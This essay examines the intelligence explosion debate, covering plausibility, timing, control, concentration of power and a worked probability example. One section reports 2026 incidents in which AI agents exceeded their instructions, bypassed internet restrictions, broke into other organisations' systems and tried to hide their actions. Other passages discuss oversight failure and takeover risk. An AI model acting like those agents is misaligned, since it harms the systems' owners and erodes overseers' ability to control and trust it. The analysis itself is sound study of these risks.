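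Human control is easier to keep if AI can't outwit its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that chance decides much of what happens in these areas and that skilled people already perform close to the best possible level.

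Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think that they forecast as well as is possible. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training, not biology. They argued that huge amounts of calculation help in chess but add little to what a good team with simple software can do in forecasting.

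They may be right about elections, but a power struggle could depend on other skills. Speed and numbers help much more in hacking than in forecasting, and an AI system can search millions of lines of code for weaknesses around the clock. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

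They have also become less optimistic about control. In September 2025 they wrote that control without alignment didn't "even seem particularly hard". A year later, they said that preventing future incidents is still an unsolved problem and that control will keep pace with better agents only if companies invest enough in it. They still think an extra dollar does more good spent on control than on alignment.

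### Three routes to harm

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks from AI. Society could have too little time to adapt, people could lose the ability to oversee AI, and checks on power could weaken.

Time to adapt matters most where attackers can use AI more fully than defenders can. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while health services have to make and distribute a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, although organisations would still need time to install fixes. The order of inventions also matters, because a model that can help design a virus might arrive before developers have reliable safeguards against misuse.

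The slow spread of AI through the economy makes an economic explosion less likely, but it makes the danger from attacks worse if attackers adopt new technology quickly and hospitals adopt it slowly.

Oversight could fail because people would do less of the research, leaving them fewer chances to notice problems and gradually eroding their expertise to recognise them. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to supervise other AI, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system could also build its own aims into its successors. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

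Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual trust is weakest on this question. Their argument concerns customers, who can refuse an unreliable product. But AI companies use their newest models on their own research before customers see them, and an explosion would begin in that research. Narayanan and Kapoor now say their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing.

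The last route doesn't require misaligned AI. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no state, company or branch of government can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. Leaders with private access to the best AI could use it to manipulate important decision-makers. Today, someone who wants to seize power needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. In the longer run, perfectly obedient AI would remove that obstacle, so success at alignment could make this problem worse.

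Narayanan and Kapoor do not directly answer the military version, because they expressly leave military AI out of their analysis. They do worry about concentrated power. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they conclude that if a company were so large that a single AI failure could do catastrophic damage, its size would be a bigger problem than the risk of accidents.

Chan and colleagues call all of these effects uncertain. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI could also speed up safety research, rivals could catch up, and advances that favour defence could make the world more stable.

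These doubts don't apply equally to every route to power. Slow experiments are a good reason not to expect new weapons factories within months, but they hardly limit hacking or persuasion. Chan and colleagues give cybersecurity and mathematics as their two examples of narrow fields, and cyberspace as their example of where a modest military lead could become decisive. An intelligence explosion confined to one such field could therefore upset the balance of power between states even if it did little for the economy.

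### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in which their AI agents went beyond their instructions. Some bypassed restrictions on internet access or broke into other organisations' systems, and some tried to hide what they had done. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that people now cite such behaviour as evidence that AI may become hard to control, and examines how far it supports that claim.

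Several commentators think the incident is weak support for the claim. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the real lesson is how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Many security specialists blame the companies for neglecting basic precautions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond, one of Chan's co-authors, who distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves from a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The incident fell into the milder category.

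The incidents don't show that AI systems want power or could defeat serious safeguards, but they do count against Hawkins's reassurance. While trying to complete the tasks their developers had set, agents did things the developers had forbidden, and whether the agents had wishes of their own made no difference to the organisations whose systems they entered. This is a small version of the harm without malice that Muehlhauser described.

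Narayanan and Kapoor say that known methods of control would have prevented the best-known incident, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This is a serious problem for their position, which depends on the controls working and on companies using them. Companies racing each other through an intelligence explosion would be even less willing to use them.

They also see support for their view that problems will appear gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That is partly a selection effect, since an agent that hid its actions well would not be on the list. Still, outside investigators studied the incidents and companies began to report them more openly, so people had a chance to learn from weaker systems. They would have fewer such chances if each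 new model were a much bigger jump.

### When the defences concentrate power

Some protections against losing control could make power more unequal. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan objects that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. Limiting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, for example, leaves everyone else dependent on them. He also thinks restricting the spread of AI makes the eventual shocks more sudden. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to be able to slow automated research, admit that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

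In an early example, the company that agents attacked in one of the 2026 incidents could not defend itself with leading OpenAI or Anthropic models and had to use Chinese models instead, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The US government had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. More than 40 companies and other organisations have since formed an alliance, led by Nvidia, to share open security tools, though Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort.

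## How does an argument over one claim change the others?

AI could transform civilisation even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. Hacking, concentrated power and a gradual loss of control don't require one. Whether showing that an explosion is implausible also settles the claims about its timing and effects depends on how the three claims are connected.

### How the claims depend on each other

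The timing claim depends on the plausibility claim, because an explosion can't happen by 2161 if it can't happen at all. So the chance of an explosion within 150 years can't be higher than the chance that one is possible. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that an explosion is possible has to reject the claim that one is likely within 150 years, even if they are sure it would come in time if it were possible.

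Years without an explosion can also count against its plausibility, but only once the conditions for one exist. The lack of an explosion before 2011 showed very little, because computers couldn't do research. Suppose instead that AI took over all AI research, and that an explosion, if possible, had a 90% chance of following within ten years. If ten years then passed without one, someone who had put the chance that an explosion was possible at 30% should lower that estimate to about 4%.

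The claim about size is different because it is conditional. As lukeprog words it, an explosion *would* have a massive impact, which can be true even if one never happens. Similarly, an asteroid ten kilometres wide would devastate the Earth if it hit, even if none is on its way.

Muehlhauser and Salamon forecast human-level AI this century and argue that an intelligence explosion may follow it. They also argue that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. A critic could refute the forecast without refuting either of the other two arguments. Likewise, Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt accelerating growth, but none of them is about what an explosion would do.

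### A worked example

Governments mostly want to know how likely AI is to have a massive impact by any route. Suppose that:

- the chance that an explosion is possible is 30%;
- if it is possible, the chance that it happens in time is 80%;
- if it happens, the chance of a massive impact is 90%;
- if it doesn't happen, the chance of a massive impact is still 40%.

Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 30% chance of being plausible and, if it is plausible, an 80% chance of coming within 150 years. The chance of an explosion in that time is then 24% (0.3 × 0.8). If the chance of a massive impact is 90% with an explosion and 40% without one, the total chance of a massive impact is 52% (0.24 × 90% + 0.76 × 40%). If a critic persuades us to cut plausibility to 10%, the chance of an explosion falls by two-thirds, to 8%, but the chance of a massive impact falls only to 44%.

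Someone who thinks that AI has just a 5% chance of a massive impact without an explosion should react much more strongly.

| Plausibility | Massive impact, if 40% likely without an explosion | Massive impact, if 5% likely without an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 46% |
| 30% | 52% | 25% |
| 10% | 44% | 12% |
| 0% | 40% | 5% |

In the original example, the chance of a massive impact without an explosion matters most. Raising it by ten percentage points adds 7.6 points to the total, while the same increase in plausibility adds 4 points and the same increase in timing adds 1.5. For the person who starts at 5%, ten more points of plausibility add 6.8, so arguments about diminishing returns matter almost as much as arguments about ordinary AI.

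One argument can also lower more than one estimate. Evidence that ideas in AI research run out quickly would mainly make an intelligence explosion less plausible. Evidence that AI can't learn messy real-world work would also lower the chance of a massive impact without an explosion. If such evidence cut plausibility to 10% and that chance from 40% to 20%, the total chance of a massive impact would halve, from 52% to 26%.

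The 40% also depends on what "massive" means. In forecasts for 2040, the expert panel gave AI, on average, a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity, but only a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as farming. Those forecasts didn't exclude an explosion, so they can't simply replace the 40%, but they show that two people could expect the same effects from AI and still give very different chances that those effects will be "massive".

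### Smith's case for changing the subject

Noah Smith, writing on Noahpinion in November 2026, doubts that people should spend so much time debating an intelligence explosion. He argues that if one is possible, no realistic policy will prevent it, and that halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He thinks frightened governments could slow AI down but not stop it, and that an explosion would immediately outpace alignment research.

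This argument leaves out rules that would still apply after an explosion had begun. A compulsory wait between generations of AI would delay the start and make every round take longer. A few years could also be enough to secure the leading companies against theft, as Christiano proposes.

Smith's other argument is stronger. In three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion. If steady progress continues, he expects AI to look like a god within our lifetimes even without an explosion. He expected this by 2040 when he introduced a sceptical guest post by Naam, who also expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. In the worked example, Smith's argument would raise the 40% towards 90%. If the two figures were equal, the plausibility of an explosion would have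 no effect on the total.

Earlier in 2026, Smith gave reasons on Noahpinion to expect large gains from AI even if intelligence has a limit. François Chollet had suggested in March that raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, in that improvements eventually become marginal. Smith replied that AI would still have the advantages of a computer. Companies can build more of it, while the human population is set to shrink. It might also find patterns in nature too complicated for any person to understand, as language models have done with language.

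He also thinks AI could collect the know-how that makes some companies hard to copy. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-printing machines so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody can write down how to make them, because each employee knows different tricks. Smith imagines AI learning such tricks from smart glasses and sensors. This is speculative, and Tom Reed expects a similar attempt at the chipmaker TSMC to fail at first.

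### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that the transition to superintelligence would probably be a "slow takeoff". He defined this as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, while at 3% a year doubling takes more than 23 years.

Christiano reasoned that people usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and that a somewhat worse superintelligence would have almost as big an impact. So before AI makes the economy grow by 100% a year, there should be AI that makes it grow by perhaps 50%. He acknowledged that nuclear weapons were a big exception. On his view, gradual progress means that more of the impact comes before superintelligence, so a critic who shows that progress will be gradual has not shown that its impact will be small.

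On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the AI progress in a forecast by Tom Davidson to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are gradual and continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. In that forecast, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed Christiano's reasoning (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may not have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of what makes a human brain work, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Institutions can also limit the impact of earlier systems. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. Yudkowsky therefore expected economic growth to stay on its usual path until AI abruptly ended the world.

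The evidence as of 2026 partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. AI has improved through many generations, each fairly close to the last, which fits Christiano's view. But its effect on GDP is small compared with its abilities, which fits Yudkowsky's. Their main disagreement remains open, because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

GDP may also be a poor test of whether an intelligence explosion is happening. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part is 0.1% of the economy and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth is 3.2% in the first year, 8% in the fourth, 37% in the sixth and 129% in the eighth. The economy appears to explode, but the AI part grew at the same rate throughout, so there was no intelligence explosion.

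With these numbers, the takeoff barely counts as slow. If the AI part quadrupled every year instead, output would start its first one-year doubling before the first four-year doubling finished, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. The example assumes that AI can make up for a shortage of anything else, but Jones's weak links would slow the growth.

### Why speed still matters

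Equally capable AI can do very different amounts of harm depending on how quickly it arrives. If people work for about 40 years, some 2.5% of workers retire each year. If AI takes over 10% of jobs, retirements could in principle absorb all the losses over ten years, but only a quarter of them in one year.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that economic change may do more harm the faster it happens, as some economists argue it did when Chinese imports grew quickly and American factories closed. They add that rapid change could briefly give political elites more power, which those elites could use to take control of institutions.

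This is a good reply to Smith, because it changes what we should be estimating. Suppose the chance of a *disaster* is 30% with an explosion and 5% without one. With the same 24% chance of an explosion, the total chance of disaster is 11%. Cutting the plausibility of an explosion from 30% to 10% lowers that total to 7%, a fall of more than a third. The same cut lowered the chance of a massive impact by less than a sixth. So the debate about an explosion may matter little to an investor who only wants to know whether AI will be important, but a lot to a government deciding how much time it has to prepare.

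Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, but he never meant that view to be reassuring. In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Mowshowitz comments that, apart from the dates, Christiano is describing much the same world as he might have in 2016.

### When one claim changes the facts behind another

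An argument about how much an intelligence explosion would change can also affect the claims about timing and plausibility. If AI earns little, companies can buy fewer chips, which delays any explosion. Low revenue also makes an explosion less plausible, because the feedback loop through the wider economy would contribute less to any acceleration.

Investors can break this link for a while. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the leading companies are financed more by expectations of future revenue than by current revenue. Belief in an explosion can therefore help to bring one about. A convincing sceptic could delay it by making investors more cautious. Someone who argued convincingly that an explosion was plausible, hoping to slow AI down, might instead attract money to it.

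Visible impact can also cause delay by provoking political resistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from *The Economist* showing that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In September, Jasmine Sun said on the podcast episode *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun) that public anger about data centres had merged with fears about AI safety after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

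All this happened while AI's measured effect on the economy was still small, so resistance can begin before AI transforms the economy. But the resistance may not last. Smith quotes Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that the advantages of automation are so compelling that any country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Evidence about compute can support one claim while undermining another. If most progress comes from larger training runs, that is a reason to expect strong AI early, because companies can keep buying chips without waiting for a conceptual breakthrough. It is also a reason to doubt that AI systems doing research on a fixed number of chips could speed up progress by themselves.

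Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year while compute grows, but would rise only 1.5-fold a year if compute stayed fixed. Someone who wrongly assumed that the tripling would continue on fixed compute would still forecast correctly for as long as compute kept growing. Once compute stopped growing, algorithms would improve at 37% of the pace that person expected, measured in doublings per year. So a correct forecast of strong AI in 2028 would be weak evidence for a software-driven explosion in 2029.

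AGI could arrive early and still have a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest case that this combination is the safest. Its authors associate the view with OpenAI and found the case stronger than they had expected.

### What Thorstad concludes

Thorstad thinks doubts about an explosion should change several practical decisions, including whether to have one's brain or body preserved. Some optimists hope to live on as digital copies after the singularity, and companies already offer preservation for that purpose. The longer the wait, the more likely the method or the company will fail. The decision is especially serious for anyone considering preservation while still alive, because the procedure would kill them.

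He makes a similar argument about windfall clauses, under which AI companies would promise to share profits above a certain level. If an explosion is coming, runaway profits are among the most important policy problems in the world. If it isn't, the clauses are still worthwhile but less urgent.

His main target is the argument by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could soon cause human extinction. Without an explosion, he says, anyone who still fears such a catastrophe has three harder things to show:

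1. One AI system could dominate the world even though its rivals had more time to compete and people had more time to react.
2. AI without overwhelming mental powers could still destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Hacking, money and influence may not be enough, since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short.
3. Safety work is urgent now, although it may be useless for later kinds of AI, and later generations will be richer and better informed.

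Harris adds in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* that these doubts may weaken the case for longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top priority, because longtermists often use preventing AI catastrophe as a central example.

Thorstad's second requirement is the hardest to meet. The third depends on when dangerous AI arrives, a separate question from whether AI progress explodes. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, and that could happen within a few years through steady progress. Safety work on today's systems would then be urgent even if he is right about growth. The windfall argument has a similar gap, because a few companies could earn enormous profits without an intelligence explosion.

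### Acting on small probabilities

Advocates can accept that an explosion is unlikely and still want to prepare for it. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100 billion of damage if an explosion came and do nothing otherwise. It would be worth buying for $1 billion if the chance of an explosion were above 1%, and for $20 billion if the chance were above 20%. In the worked example, cutting plausibility from 30% to 10% lowered the chance of an explosion from 24% to 8%. The $20 billion safeguard would then no longer be worth buying, but the $1 billion one still would.

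Fist and Khan make this kind of argument in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They want the US government to take "low-regret" steps now, which would do little harm if the risks turn out to be overblown, so that it can slow automated AI research later if necessary. They accept that slowing down has a downside, since AI could bring new cures and abundant robot labour. The calculation has to include a small chance of an enormous benefit as well as a small chance of an enormous loss.

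Critics object that the reasoning can justify almost anything. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However little you trust the stranger, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Some philosophers accept this kind of conclusion. A paper by Hayden Wilkinson defends "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of a great enough good can be better than a near-certain smaller one. Wilkinson's example is a choice between giving £1,500 for mosquito nets, which would probably save a life, and giving it to a speculative project to simulate brains that might live on indefinitely.

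Most advocates don't need fanaticism, because they don't think the probabilities are tiny. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that the median researcher in Katja Grace's survey gave a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI, depending on how the question was worded. People insure their houses against much less likely events. But that figure covers every way AI could go wrong, so it is not an estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion.

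The same reasoning applies to dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. But he argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Changing the definition halfway

Both sides can appear to win by changing what "intelligence explosion" means between one claim and the next. Suppose the loose sense is several years of progress squeezed into one, and the strict sense is a rapid rise to something vastly beyond human intelligence. With made-up probabilities, and leaving out timing:

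| Definition used | Chance that it happens | Chance of massive impact if it does | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose throughout | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Strict throughout | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Loose for plausibility, strict for size | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Strict for plausibility, loose for size | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

An advocate who makes the switch in the third row raises a 30% chance to 57%, while a critic who makes the opposite switch lowers it to 2.5%.

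Woodhouse comes close to the advocate's version in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*. He argues that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement because its progress may have doubled in speed, and that what follows will transform every life on the planet. But Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define the term as a technology that has *fully automated* its own improvement. METR found that fully autonomous contributions at Anthropic were still small, so the company had not met that definition.

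Smith has used "intelligence explosion" in both senses. In his earlier post on Noahpinion, he wrote that not much had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion". In November he called an explosion a sudden leap to godlike abilities and treated it as something that might never happen. The earlier remark is good evidence that fast AI progress can leave daily life much the same, but it is almost no evidence about the impact of a sudden leap.

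Critics make the opposite switch when they use Thorstad's argument against growth over many orders of magnitude to dismiss a tenfold speed-up. Thorstad doesn't use it that way.

Even the meaning of "sooner" can change. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because the impact comes earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence but later relative to today. The two could therefore agree on a complete timeline and still disagree about which takeoff comes "sooner".
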